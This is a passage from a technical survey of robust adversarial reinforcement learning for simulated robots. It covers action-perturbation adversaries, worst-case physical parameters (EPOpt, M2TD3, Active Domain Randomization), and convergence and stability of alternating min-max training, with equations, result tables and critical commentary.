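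$$\max_s|V_k(s)-V^*(s)|\;\le\;(1-\beta+\gamma\beta)\,\max_s|V_{k-1}(s)-V^*(s)|.$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ and full steps ($\beta=1$), the bound shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each round, so it halves every 69 rounds. With $\beta=0.1$, halving it takes 693 rounds, and each round requires solving a whole decision process. Tessler and colleagues expect small steps to be less sensitive to calculation errors, but they leave the proof to later work. This is hard to prove because a small change in the adversary can completely change the protagonist's best response.

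$V_k$ approaches $V^*$ from above because each $\nu_k$ is at most as damaging as the equilibrium adversary. Anyone who stops early and treats $V_k$ as the guaranteed return will therefore overestimate that return.

Step 2 is simple only in the probabilistic model. In the noisy model, the adversary's best action depends on the protagonist's simultaneous action, so step 2 becomes a small zero-sum game in each state, with randomized strategies allowed. Solving all of these games exactly would give a similar convergence result, but picking the action with the lowest $Q$ does not guarantee convergence.

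The deep version builds on DDPG. It has a deterministic network for each player and one critic, which estimates $Q$ for the two players together. During training, the robot executes the replaced or blended action, and the algorithm stores this action with the reward and the next state. In the probabilistic model the critic then learns to predict

$$r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\pi(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',\nu(s'))\big],$$

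and in the noisy model $r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',(1-\alpha)\pi(s')+\alpha\nu(s')\big)$. The protagonist's parameters move in the direction that raises $Q$ and the adversary's in the direction that lowers it, with several protagonist updates for each adversary update.

The convergence guarantee doesn't hold for the deep algorithm. It assumes exact values and a full best response in every round, whereas the network is trained with an approximate critic and perhaps ten gradient steps per round. The noisy variant has even less support, because it borrows a scheme that was never proven to converge for that model. Its deterministic networks also can't represent the random policies it may need. Tessler and colleagues therefore call the deep algorithm a heuristic.

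### The Hopper sweep and the other MuJoCo tasks

Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on Hopper. They tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, several ratios of protagonist to adversary updates, and three exploration noise settings (including no noise). They trained each configuration five times, then ran the final policies for 100 episodes with no adversary, on robots whose masses differed from those in training. The baseline was DDPG with the exploration noise setting that worked best for it.

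The probabilistic variant did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse on either side. The noisy variant often matched it, but its scores followed no clear pattern, and slight changes in the settings could change performance radically. The remaining tasks used $\alpha=0.1$ for both variants. For each adversary update, the protagonist got ten updates in the probabilistic variant and one in the noisy variant.

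These settings were chosen for their scores on Hopper with altered masses, so the other tasks are the fairer test. On most of them, both variants beat DDPG when the mass changed and when random actions sometimes replaced the policy's own. They also beat DDPG when nothing disturbed the robot, as the 2017 method had beaten TRPO.

Two further experiments offer clues to why this happens. The probabilistic variant beat the baseline on Hopper even with no exploration noise, which suggests the adversary's interruptions provide useful exploration. Tessler and colleagues then let the protagonist collect all the data undisturbed and used the adversary only when computing the updates. The noisy variant kept most of its gain, but the probabilistic variant needed the adversary during both data collection and updates. So the noisy variant's benefit seems to come mainly from the altered training objective,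 which may favor policies that don't depend on exact motor commands.

The clear failure was the inverted pendulum, where the probabilistic variant did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, and that an adversary with too large an $\alpha$ can prevent the protagonist from balancing the pole. The second explanation is plausible because one fall ends the episode, and over 1,000 steps with $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary controls about 100 steps and gets three in a row about once.

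They also reversed the schedule, giving the adversary several updates for each protagonist update. In theory the order shouldn't matter in the probabilistic model, but the scores dropped. This could be because the total number of updates stayed the same, so the protagonist got fewer of them.

### How many episodes the probabilistic model needs

The policy iteration above assumes that the transition function and the rewards are known. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, removed that assumption for problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Since the two players' choices separate, the best guaranteed return from state $s$ at step $h$ satisfies

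$$V^*_h(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q^*_h(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q^*_h(s,b),$$

and an algorithm can solve this backward from the last step.

ARRLC estimates the transitions and rewards from the episodes played so far. For each action, it keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of $Q^*$, which get closer as it collects more data. The protagonist chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and the adversary chooses the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. The simulator executes the adversary's action with probability $\alpha$ and the protagonist's otherwise. With high probability, the gap between the two estimates at the starting state bounds how much worse the current policy is than the best one. ARRLC returns the policy with the smallest gap, along with that gap as a certificate.

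For rewards between 0 and 1 and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, ARRLC needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy whose guaranteed return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This matches the known minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning up to logarithmic factors, so robustness to replaced actions requires almost no extra episodes, at least in the order of growth.

Algorithms for general zero-sum games have weaker bounds. Nash-VI must learn about every pair of actions, which multiplies the number of episodes required by $A$, and V-learning adds a factor of $H^2$. Liu and colleagues also propose a simpler algorithm, AR-UCBH, which doesn't estimate the transitions and has a bound of the same order as V-learning's. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes for a problem with 48 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, leaving out constants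 and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Order of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ARRLC | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 192 million |
| Nash-VI | $SA^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 768 million |
| V-learning, AR-UCBH | $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ | 1.9 trillion |

These are worst-case figures, and typical problems may need far fewer episodes. They don't apply directly to a robot like Hopper, which has continuous joint angles and torques.

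The example is the same size as Cliff Walking, one of the two tasks Liu and colleagues used for tests. Cliff Walking is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start and the goal in the bottom corners and a cliff along the ten cells between them. The player loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for a fall, and a fall also sends the player back to the start. In one test, the adversary always steps down.

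The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge of the cliff for ten cells. If the adversary takes over one step in five, the player falls on 89% of attempts. Walking one row higher adds only two moves, and the player then falls only if the adversary takes over two steps in a row.

Liu and colleagues trained with $\alpha=0.2$, then tested with various probabilities of replacing the policy's action with a random one or one from a fixed adversary. Overall, ARRLC scored much higher than a similar algorithm without an adversary, including on the inverted pendulum, where the fixed adversary applied a force of 0.5 N to the left. So an $\alpha$ of twice the value in the failed 2019 experiment didn't prevent learning on that task, although the episodes here lasted only 100 steps.

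### Computing the worst action change

A learned adversary needs its own training data and may still be weaker than the worst one permitted. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses no separate adversary network. It uses a variant of the noisy model in which the robot executes $a+\delta$, where each component of $\delta$ has magnitude at most $\delta_{\max}$. With motor commands scaled from −1 to 1, $\delta_{\max}$ is between 0.15 and 0.3, depending on the task.

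The method adds a second critic, $Q_{\text{adv}}$, that estimates the return when the most damaging $\delta$ follows at every later step. For a deterministic policy, its training target is

$$r+\gamma\min_{|\delta|\le\delta_{\max}}Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s',\pi(s')+\delta\big).$$

The algorithm searches for the minimum with 15 to 20 gradient steps on $\delta$. If the minimum is exact and the policy stays fixed, repeating this update provably converges to the policy's return against its worst adversary. With neural networks, the accuracy of this estimate depends on how accurate the critic is and how close the gradient search gets to the minimum.

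Nie and colleagues also claim that the full procedure, which also improves the policy, converges to the optimal policy. However, their proof swaps the order of the maximum over actions and the minimum over disturbances without justification, and the swap can change the result. For example, for the squared reward with $\delta_{\max}=0.2$, the best fixed action guarantees 0.64, while the reversed order gives 1.

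The policy update gives the ordinary critic a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 and $Q_{\text{adv}}$ the rest, so the policy isn't optimized only for the worst case. In the version built on TD3, an improved form of DDPG, the gradients from the two critics sometimes conflict. When they do, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each gradient before combining them.

To test the finished policies, Nie and colleagues trained a new $Q_{\text{adv}}$ for each one and applied the disturbance that minimized it. They compared their method with plain TD3, TD3 trained with random action noise, and whichever of the two 2019 variants scored higher. Each cell in the table gives the average return without disturbance, then the return under this attack. Ant is a four-legged robot.

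| Task | TD3 | TD3 with random noise | Better 2019 variant | Adversary-aware TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

The new method has the highest average in every row, with and without the attack. Under attack on Ant, it beats training with random noise by 723 points, which is more than the standard errors of about 400 to 450. On the other three tasks, its lead is smaller than the standard errors, which are about 150 on Hopper and 300 to 500 on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The evidence is stronger for the PPO version, which scored 2575 on Hopper under the same kind of attack, compared with 1773 for PPO trained with random noise, with standard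 errors below 200.

The 2019 variants did worse than TD3 without disturbance on all four tasks, which conflicts with the gains that Tessler and colleagues found over DDPG. Those gains may depend on DDPG being a weaker baseline. The comparison by Nie and colleagues is also uneven, because they tuned their own method for each task but ran the 2019 variants with the settings recommended that year.

In their Walker2d experiments, random disturbances of up to 0.2 reduced plain TD3's return by less than 1%, from 3953 to 3925. Disturbances chosen by the attack, within the same limit, reduced it by 81%. A policy can therefore perform well under random action noise and still lose most of its return under an attack.

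Robustness came at a price in computing time, mostly because of the search for $\delta$. For the same number of steps on Walker2d, training took 5.4 hours instead of 1.9, although the new method needed only 2.7 hours to match TD3's undisturbed return. Nie and colleagues then attacked the Walker2d policies, trained with $\delta_{\max}=0.2$, at other strengths:

| Limit on the attack | TD3 | Adversary-aware TD3 |
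|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2492 | 4099 |
| 0.2 | 740 | 1172 |
| 0.3 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 351 |

The adversary-aware policy kept 87% of its undisturbed return at half the training strength, but only 25% at the strength it had trained for.

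## Adversarial choice of physical parameters

Pushes and altered commands can only approximate a heavier torso or a more slippery floor. If the simulator lets the designer set masses, friction and damping directly, an adversary can choose those values instead. If the values are limited to sensible ranges, the worst case is a robot that could exist. But the designer has to list the parameters that might be wrong, and Pinto and colleagues used forces to avoid having to do that.

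### Means, worst fractions and minimums

Suppose policy A earns returns of 100, 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 30 and 10 in ten equally likely simulators. Its mean return is 71 and its minimum is 10. The average over the worst fifth, the two simulators with returns of 30 and 10, is 20. This is the CVaR at level $\varepsilon=0.2$. In general,

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\;\big|\;J(\pi,\xi)\le q_\varepsilon\big],$$

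where $\xi$ is the list of simulator parameters, as before, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of simulators give a return of $q_\varepsilon$ or less. Setting $\varepsilon=1$ gives the mean, and shrinking $\varepsilon$ toward 0 gives the minimum.

Compare policy B, which returns 60 everywhere, and policy C, which returns 90 in nine simulators and 5 in the tenth.

| Policy | Mean | Worst-fifth average | Minimum |
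|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 81.5 | 47.5 | 5 |

Domain randomization maximizes the mean, so it ranks A above B. CVaR at 0.2 and the max-min objective both rank B above A. The CVaR ranking depends on the level. A averages 55.8 over its worst six simulators but 60.7 over its worst seven, so CVaR at $\varepsilon=0.7$ also ranks A above B. CVaR at 0.2 ranks policy C well above A, while max-min ranks C below A because of a 5-point difference in one simulator. CVaR is therefore less sensitive to a single extreme simulator that may not resemble any real robot.

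### EPOpt

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained policies for this objective. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw 240 parameter lists from the distribution $p(\xi)$ and run one episode in each simulator.
2. Sort the episodes by return and keep the worst fraction $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that leaves 24.
3. Use those episodes for one TRPO update of the policy.

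EPOpt has no second network, because sorting the episodes selects the difficult simulators. One episode is a noisy measure of a simulator's difficulty, though, so an unlucky episode in an easy simulator can also be selected. Training on failures from the start was also unstable, because policy gradients need some good episodes to reinforce and the selection removes them. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore ran 100 iterations with $\varepsilon=1$ before switching to the smaller value for another 100.

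The first EPOpt test on Hopper varied only the torso mass. With TRPO policies trained at a mass of 3, 6 or 9, the robot fell over when the mass differed even slightly from the training value. With the EPOpt policy, trained on masses around 6, it hopped well across the range from 3 to 9. The second test also varied ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table gives returns over a grid of these parameters.

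| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

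The row for $\varepsilon=1$ is ordinary domain randomization, and it accounts for the whole improvement in the mean. Keeping only the worst tenth of episodes lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 lowers the mean further and barely raises the 10th percentile, perhaps because 12 episodes are too few for a reliable update. Rajeswaran and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

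The EPOpt paper also reports a policy trained with the torso mass fixed at 6 while the other three parameters varied. This policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass had varied in training. On HalfCheetah, the EPOpt policy did well across the whole training distribution, but the results are shown as heat maps without numbers. Unlike the standard task, this version of HalfCheetah ended the episode after a fall and gave a bonus for staying up.

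EPOpt can also refit $p(\xi)$ to data from the target robot. The algorithm runs the current policy there for an episode and records the trajectory $\tau$. It then draws candidate parameters $\xi_i$ from a sampling distribution $g$ and gives each the weight

$$w_i\;\propto\;L(\tau\mid\xi_i)\,\frac{p(\xi_i)}{g(\xi_i)},$$

where $L(\tau\mid\xi_i)$ is the probability that a simulator with parameters $\xi_i$ would produce that trajectory. The weighted candidates define the new distribution, and training continues on it.

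To test this, Rajeswaran and colleagues used a simulated Hopper whose mass and friction were far from the initial guess. The return passed 2500 after 5 target episodes, and 11 episodes were enough to learn a good policy. They estimate that TRPO would need more than 20,000 episodes to learn the task from scratch on the target. This was a favorable case because the right mass and friction reproduced the target exactly, whereas a real robot may differ from every simulator in the family.

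### Searching for the worst parameters with a critic

Random sampling is slow to find rare bad combinations of parameters. If a policy fails only when each of three parameters is in the worst tenth of its range, uniform sampling produces that case once in 1,000 episodes on average. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M2TD3, which uses gradient descent to search for such cases. M2TD3 builds on TD3 and optimizes the max-min objective over parameters that stay fixed for an episode.

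Its critic takes the parameters as an extra input. $Q(s,a,\xi)$ estimates the return from action $a$ in state $s$ when the simulator has parameters $\xi$, and its training target is

$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s'),\xi\big).$$

Since $Q$ is a neural network, the algorithm can compute how a small change in mass or friction would change the predicted return. It keeps five candidates for the worst parameters and trains as follows:

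1. At the start of each episode, draw parameters near one of the candidates, favoring those that have often been the worst. For the first 100,000 steps, draw from the whole range instead, so that the critic learns about all of it.
2. Store every transition together with its parameters, and train the critic on past transitions.
3. At every second step, find the candidate with the lowest predicted return. Change the policy to raise that return, and change the candidate to lower it.
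4. Replace a candidate with a random one if it gets too close to another or is rarely the worst.

One candidate isn't enough because the worst case changes as the policy improves. In the HalfCheetah experiment with varying friction, the worst-case coefficient kept switching between 0.1, 0.5 and 4. On the inverted pendulum with varying pole mass, the worst-case return averaged 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten, although the standard errors are around 100.

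Tanabe and colleagues built 19 MuJoCo tasks with one to three varying parameters and trained each method ten times on each task. They tested ten values of every parameter, in all combinations. Each cell below gives the return for the worst combination, then the average over all combinations. The last column gives results for an adaptation of the 2017 method in which a DDPG adversary chooses the parameters.

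| Task and varying parameters | M2TD3 | Domain randomization | Adapted 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, pole mass | 822 / 966 | 318 / 932 | 153 / 421 |
| Ant, masses of torso and one leg | 4130 / 5440 | 1640 / 6320 | −1770 / −1000 |
| Walker2d, friction and torso mass | 3140 / 4720 | 2310 / 4540 | 60 / 260 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 4 | 3140 / 3890 | 3190 / 5930 | −550 / −460 |
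| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 3 | 5270 / 6000 | 6760 / 8110 | −520 / −420 |
| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 2 | 2880 / 2960 | 3420 / 3440 | 510 / 560 |

M2TD3 had a better worst case than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks and a better average on 6. Some of these differences, such as the one in the worst case on Walker2d, are small compared with the standard errors, but the gains on the pendulum and Ant are not.

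In the last two rows, which are from tasks with smaller uncertainty sets, domain randomization had the better worst-case return, even though only M2TD3 optimizes it. A perfect max-min optimizer would have done at least as well as domain randomization, so M2TD3 must have found suboptimal policies. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns vary little across the set, maximizing the average also raises the worst case and is easier. On the Hopper task, TD3 trained only at the default friction had a worst-case return of 2840, about the same as M2TD3's, so the adversary didn't improve the worst case there.

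The adapted 2017 method did badly on every task, partly because it uses DDPG, a weaker algorithm than TD3. But a DDPG version of M2TD3 still scored 649 in the worst case on the pendulum, compared with 153 for the adapted method. Tanabe and colleagues blame the 2017 method's alternating updates, which may never converge.

### Seeking informative simulators

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, still learned which parameters to choose but dropped the zero-sum game, which they considered a source of instability. They started from a simulated moon lander whose engine strength ranged from 8 to 20, with weaker engines making the task harder. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the full range than one trained on all of it. Extra training on hard simulators can therefore help, but a designer usually doesn't know in advance which ones are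 hard.

Their method trains a group of 10 to 15 small policies to propose simulator parameters. The protagonist runs in each proposed simulator and also in the nominal environment. A classifier predicts from the recorded motion which environment produced it, and the proposing policies earn reward when it is correct. This reward doesn't include the protagonist's return. As the protagonist learns to move in a region of parameter space as it does in the nominal environment, the classifier becomes less accurate there and the proposing policies move to other regions. A repelling term in their updates keeps them from all choosing the same parameters.

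On the lander, the proposers sampled engine strengths almost uniformly for 650,000 steps, concentrated on strong engines until the policy mastered them, and then moved to weak ones. Mehta and colleagues could also reuse the trained proposers and classifier for a new policy. They argue that a fully trained zero-sum adversary would be too difficult for a new policy.

Parameter ranges still need to be sensible without the adversarial game. When Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength go as low as 6, the proposers focused on strengths below about 8, where a safe landing is almost impossible, and the protagonist learned a useless policy. The proposers keep earning reward for such settings because an impossible simulator looks very different from the nominal one.

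*Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) avoids that problem by shifting sampling in the opposite direction, toward simulators where the policy does well, with a penalty for straying too far from the initial range. On HalfCheetah, the method narrowed the range of friction coefficients from −3 to 10 down to 0.65 to 4.39. On Hopper, however, it kept coefficients from −3 to 3, which includes negative friction, so a high return doesn't prove that a simulator is physically possible. The method may also neglect settings that are difficult but real.

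Mehta and colleagues tested their method on physical robot arms, with uniform randomization as the baseline. In the first task, the arm had to reach a target, and training varied eight parameters for joint damping and maximum torque. In the second, it had to push a puck, and training varied two parameters for the puck's friction and damping. They trained five policies per method and task in simulation and used them on the arms without further training. They then changed the joint torques by hand in the first task and the puck's friction by hand in the second. Each policy attempted 25 random goals in each setting, for a total of 125 trials per method per setting.

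The actively trained policies did about as well as the baseline or better, and their results varied less. The evidence for lower variability is weaker than 125 trials would normally provide, because all the trials come from five training runs. The experiment also had no zero-sum adversary for comparison, so it can't show that avoiding the zero-sum game helped.

### Reweighting an ensemble

EPOpt either uses an episode or discards it. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, give every simulator in an ensemble some weight, with more for the harder ones. A critic scores simulator $k$ by the average value $h_k$ of the states it leads to after one step. If $\rho_k$ is the simulator's original weight, its new weight is

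$$w_k=\frac{\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k}}{\sum_j \rho_j\,e^{-\beta h_j}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the adversary's strength. At $\beta=0$ the weights don't change, and for very large $\beta$ nearly all the weight goes to the hardest simulator. The algorithm chooses $\beta$ so that the new weights stay within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of the original ones.

If three equally likely simulators have scores of 90, 60 and 30, setting $\beta=0.023$ doubles the weight for every 30 points lost. The new weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The weighted average score is 47, between the plain average of 60 and the minimum of 30. The worst-third average would use only the simulator with the score of 30.

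A second component gives bad outcomes more weight at each step of an episode, using a duality between worst cases and exponential averages. Kim and Sreenath compared the full method with PPO, PPO with domain randomization, EPOpt and the 2017 method.

The Walker2d agents were trained with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque within 20% of their defaults, then tested with changes of up to 50%. The method roughly matched PPO within the training range and kept the highest returns outside it, where PPO's returns collapsed. Without the reweighting, performance was similar for changes of up to 10% but dropped beyond that.

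In the second task, a simulated quadrotor carried a load on a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test doubled both maximums and the range of random forces and torques. The error is the typical distance between the load and the set path.

| Method | Error, training conditions (cm) | Error, harder test (cm) | Crashes, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
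| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| 2017 method | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The new method has the lowest error in the harder test and loses almost no accuracy under training conditions. The errors leave out crashed flights, which makes the methods that crashed look more accurate. The crash rates are less convincing. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 aren't whole numbers. A policy that crashes one time in ten would also have a 12% chance of completing 20 episodes without crashing.

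### Fixed and changing parameters

A real robot's mass usually stays the same for a whole episode. EPOpt, M2TD3 and Active Domain Randomization respect this by choosing the parameters once per episode. Other methods let the adversary choose new ones at every step, which makes it at least as strong:

$$\min_{\xi_0,\xi_1,\dots}J(\pi;\xi_0,\xi_1,\dots)\;\le\;\min_{\xi}J(\pi;\xi,\xi,\dots).$$

The left side can't be higher, because keeping $\xi$ constant is one of the adversary's options.

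*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a pendulum of uncertain mass and rod length. Suppose the adversary may pick any length from 1 to 1.5 m at every step, and the simulator keeps the angle and angular velocity when the length changes. A frictionless pendulum of any fixed length, released at 60 degrees, swings up to 60 degrees on the other side. An adversary that uses 1.5 m on the way down and 1 m on the way up cuts this to 48 degrees, and the next swing to 39. A policy trying to swing this pendulum up has to overcome an energy loss that no constant rod length would cause. Changing parameters, like random forces, also give a policy with memory nothing lasting to adapt to.

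Tanabe and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by preparing for parameter changes that never happen. M3DDPG, an earlier method, assumes the worst parameters anew at each step, so its critic's target contains $\min_{\xi'}Q(s',\pi(s'),\xi')$, whereas M2TD3's contains $Q(s',\pi(s'),\xi)$. In tests that each kept the parameters fixed, M3DDPG had a worst-case return of 109 across pole masses on the pendulum, compared with 649 for the DDPG version of M2TD3. Across friction levels on HalfCheetah, the worst-case returns were −130 and 2240, respectively. Other differences between the methods may explain part of these gaps.

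Theorists call an uncertainty set with such independent choices rectangular, and they have a reason to use it: as with replaced actions, an algorithm can find the worst case state by state. Zouitine and colleagues look for a middle way by limiting how far the parameters can move in one step:

$$\|\xi_{t+1}-\xi_t\|\le L.$$

With $L=0$ the parameters stay fixed, and a large enough $L$ no longer constrains the adversary. If $L$ is 0.01 m, the pendulum's rod takes at least 50 steps to shrink from 1.5 m to 1 m. Such slow changes can represent wear.

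The worst next step now depends on the current parameters, so the state of the game becomes the pair $(s,\xi)$. Zouitine and colleagues prove that their value iteration converges if the protagonist observes both. Since a real robot can't directly measure its own friction coefficient, they also tried two versions that lack this guarantee. One receives the previous state and action as clues to the parameters, and the other receives only the current state.

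They added the limit to the 2017 method and to M2TD3. They report better results than existing robust methods on MuJoCo tasks with slowly changing parameters, and the policies stayed robust on the usual tests with fixed parameters. The first comparison favors their policies because those policies were trained for that kind of change.

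## Whether alternating training converges

Tanabe and colleagues suspected that the alternating updates of the 2017 method never converge. Each player improves against a frozen opponent, but that opponent then changes when its own turn comes. Training has converged when further updates change neither policy, and the 2017 algorithm does not guarantee this.

### Two learners that circle

Suppose each player controls a single number. The protagonist chooses $x$, the adversary chooses $y$, and the protagonist's return is $xy$. The Nash equilibrium is $x=y=0$, because when either number is zero the other player can't change the return. The gradient of the return is $y$ for the protagonist and $x$ for the adversary. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates are

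$$x\leftarrow x+0.1\,y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-0.1\,x.$$

Start at $x=1$, $y=0$. The adversary makes $y$ negative, so the protagonist lowers $x$. Once $x$ is negative, the adversary raises $y$ again, and the pair goes round the equilibrium. It also drifts outward, because

$$(x+0.1y)^2+(y-0.1x)^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2).$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, or roughly 145-fold in 1,000 steps. A smaller step size slows the growth without stopping it.

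With alternating updates, the adversary responds to the new value of $x$ instead of the old one. The quantity $x^2+y^2+0.1xy$ then stays constant, so $(x, y)$ follows a nearly circular ellipse and completes a lap about every 63 steps. The return swings between about 0.48 and −0.53, so the final return depends on when training stops. The average position over many laps approaches the equilibrium, but this helps little with neural networks, because averaging their parameters doesn't average their behavior.

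The extragradient method stops the players from circling. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial position, and uses that gradient to update from its original position.

| Updates | Distance from equilibrium after 1,000 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 145 |
| Alternating | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.007 |

*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) recounts that, in zero-sum games more generally, variants of plain gradient ascent and descent can fail to converge in their last iterate (the final pair of strategies, as opposed to the average), while extragradient and the related optimistic gradient method converge.

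### Instability in linear systems

The $xy$ game has no robot in it. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the simplest setting that does have dynamics, a linear system with a quadratic cost:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,\qquad \text{cost}=\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top R_u u_t-w_t^\top R_w w_t\big).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the protagonist's command and $w$ the disturbance. The protagonist minimizes the cost and the adversary maximizes it, while the last term penalizes the adversary's disturbances. Both policies are linear, with $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, and both players have the exact gradient. Under standard assumptions, every point where both gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, so training can't stall at any other point, although it can still make the system unstable.

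A smaller example shows how. Let $x'=(1-k)x+w$, where $x'$ is the next state and $k$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the protagonist's correction. At each step the adversary gains $x^2$ and pays $\eta^2w^2$, the price that Morimoto and Doya used. Under a constant push $w$, the state settles at $w/k$, so the adversary's profit per step is

$$w^2\Big(\frac{1}{k^2}-\eta^2\Big).$$

If $\eta<1/k$, the adversary's net reward per step is positive and it can keep pushing forever, so its total payoff has no upper limit. At $\eta=3$ and $k=0.2$, a constant push of 1 moves the state to 5, which gives the adversary a reward of 25 per step and a penalty of 9. At $k=0.5$, the same push gives a reward of only 4 for the same penalty. Both controllers return the state to zero when there is no disturbance, but only $k=0.5$ keeps the adversary's payoff bounded.

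Zhang and colleagues found the same failure in a one-dimensional system whose state grows 2.7-fold per step without control. They started from $K=-4.6$, which shrinks the state to 63% of its previous value at each step. When they froze this controller and trained the adversary, the pair went straight into instability. The adversary has no best response here, so the gradient keeps pointing toward more disturbance, however small the steps.

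The order and number of updates can also cause trouble. Starting from $K=-6.6$, which withstands the adversary, Zhang and colleagues gave each player 100 updates per turn. The adversary found its best response, $L=-2.56$, and the protagonist's updates against this frozen adversary then destabilized the system. The adversary's disturbance is proportional to the state and subtracts about $13.6x^2$ from the total cost at each step, while the protagonist's side adds $(1+K^2)x^2$. For weak enough control the total is negative, so the protagonist can lower its cost without limit by letting the state decay ever more slowly, because the frozen adversary can't react.

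The starting controller must satisfy a condition called robust stability: it must stabilize the system when there is no disturbance, and it must keep the worst-case amplification of disturbances below the limit set by the disturbance penalty. In the small example, this means $\eta>1/k$. For a general linear system, an engineer can check the condition by computing the H-infinity norm, the worst-case ratio of output size to disturbance size. The norm must be below 1 when the disturbance is scaled by its penalty.

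The remedy is a double loop:

1. Start from a robustly stable $K$.
2. Train the adversary to its best response against the current $K$, starting from no disturbance.
3. Make one small update to $K$, then go back to step 2.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every $K$ the procedure produces is robustly stable, and that the procedure reaches the equilibrium with an error bound proportional to $1/N$ after $N$ protagonist updates. If the starting controller is not robustly stable, they first adjust it to lower its H-infinity norm. After this adjustment, the run from $K=-4.6$ converged even when both players updated simultaneously, one update each at a time. Simultaneous single updates usually worked from robustly stable starts, though they have no proof for this scheme. Some runs with several adversary updates per protagonist update failed even from a robustly stable start.

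Deep reinforcement learning satisfies few of these conditions. A randomly initialized Hopper policy can't stand, and nobody can compute an H-infinity norm for it in the same way. Training a neural adversary to its best response before every protagonist update would be very slow, and extra adversary updates lowered the scores in Tessler and colleagues' Hopper experiments. However, capping the adversary's force and limiting episode length keep the returns finite. The nearest equivalent of the linear failure is probably a protagonist that falls over at once in every episode and so has no good actions to reinforce.

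### Langevin sampling

With neural networks, unlike in the linear game, both gradients can vanish at a point that isn't an equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with return $x^2y^2-xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are each between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is again $(0,0)$, but both gradients also vanish wherever $xy=0.5$.

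With $y$ fixed at $0.5$, the return is $0.25x^2-0.5x$, which is lowest at $x=1$. At the point $(1,0.5)$, the protagonist is therefore making the worst possible choice, yet its gradient is zero. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient updates with very small steps end at a false solution like this one from any start with $xy>0.5$. For example, starting at $x=y=0.79$ leads to about $(1,0.5)$. Extragradient does no better, because with very small steps it follows the same path.

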